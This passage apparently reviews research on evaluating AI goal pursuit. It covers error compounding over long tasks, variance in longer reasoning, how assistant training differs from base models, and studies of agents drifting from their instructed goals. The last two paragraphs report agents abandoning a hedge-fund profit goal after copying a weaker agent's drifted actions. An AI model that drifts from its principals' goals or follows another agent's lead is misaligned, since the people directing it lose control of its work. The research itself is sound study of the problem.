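A classification task ends after the model gives one label, so the model has no chance to detect a mistake, gather more information or try another route. These behaviours usually distinguish pursuing a goal from giving a fixed response. Everitt and colleagues could observe how many measurements a model took before it built a tower, but a single label includes no comparable behaviour to observe.

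Single-step error rates are also a poor guide to performance on long tasks. A model with a 2% chance of a fatal error at each step would complete 100 steps only 13% of the time. If it caught and repaired nine in ten of those errors, it would succeed 82% of the time. A test of single labels doesn't measure this ability to self-correct.

Long tasks can make behaviour less consistent too. Hägele and colleagues collected repeated answers to the same science questions from models trained to reason, and split the answers into two halves by the length of the reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but variance made up a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that their experiments don't settle their broader conclusion about how AI systems will fail.

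Instability in a base model is weak evidence about an assistant built from it, because further training changes the model. Before that training, a model's performance as an assistant is "pure roleplay", according to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*. Developers then train the assistant's replies specifically, and often reward good results rather than likely text. G. and Lindsey found that models trained in this way usually settle on a topic before writing the first word of a reply to an open question, while base models don't.

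Some of a base model's habits seem to persist in agents. *Technical Report* (2025) tested whether agents gradually abandon the goal in their instructions because the instructions are so far back in the text or because the agents copy patterns from their own earlier replies. Agents drifted less when the text after the instructions was filled with one repeated token than when their replies were replaced with repeated random sentences, so copying seemed to matter more than distance. This copying resembles a base model repeating the labels in its prompt.

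*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found the same weakness in newer agents. Their task was to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund, and they mostly kept to it under direct pressure to do something else. But when their context contained the actions of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted from it too.
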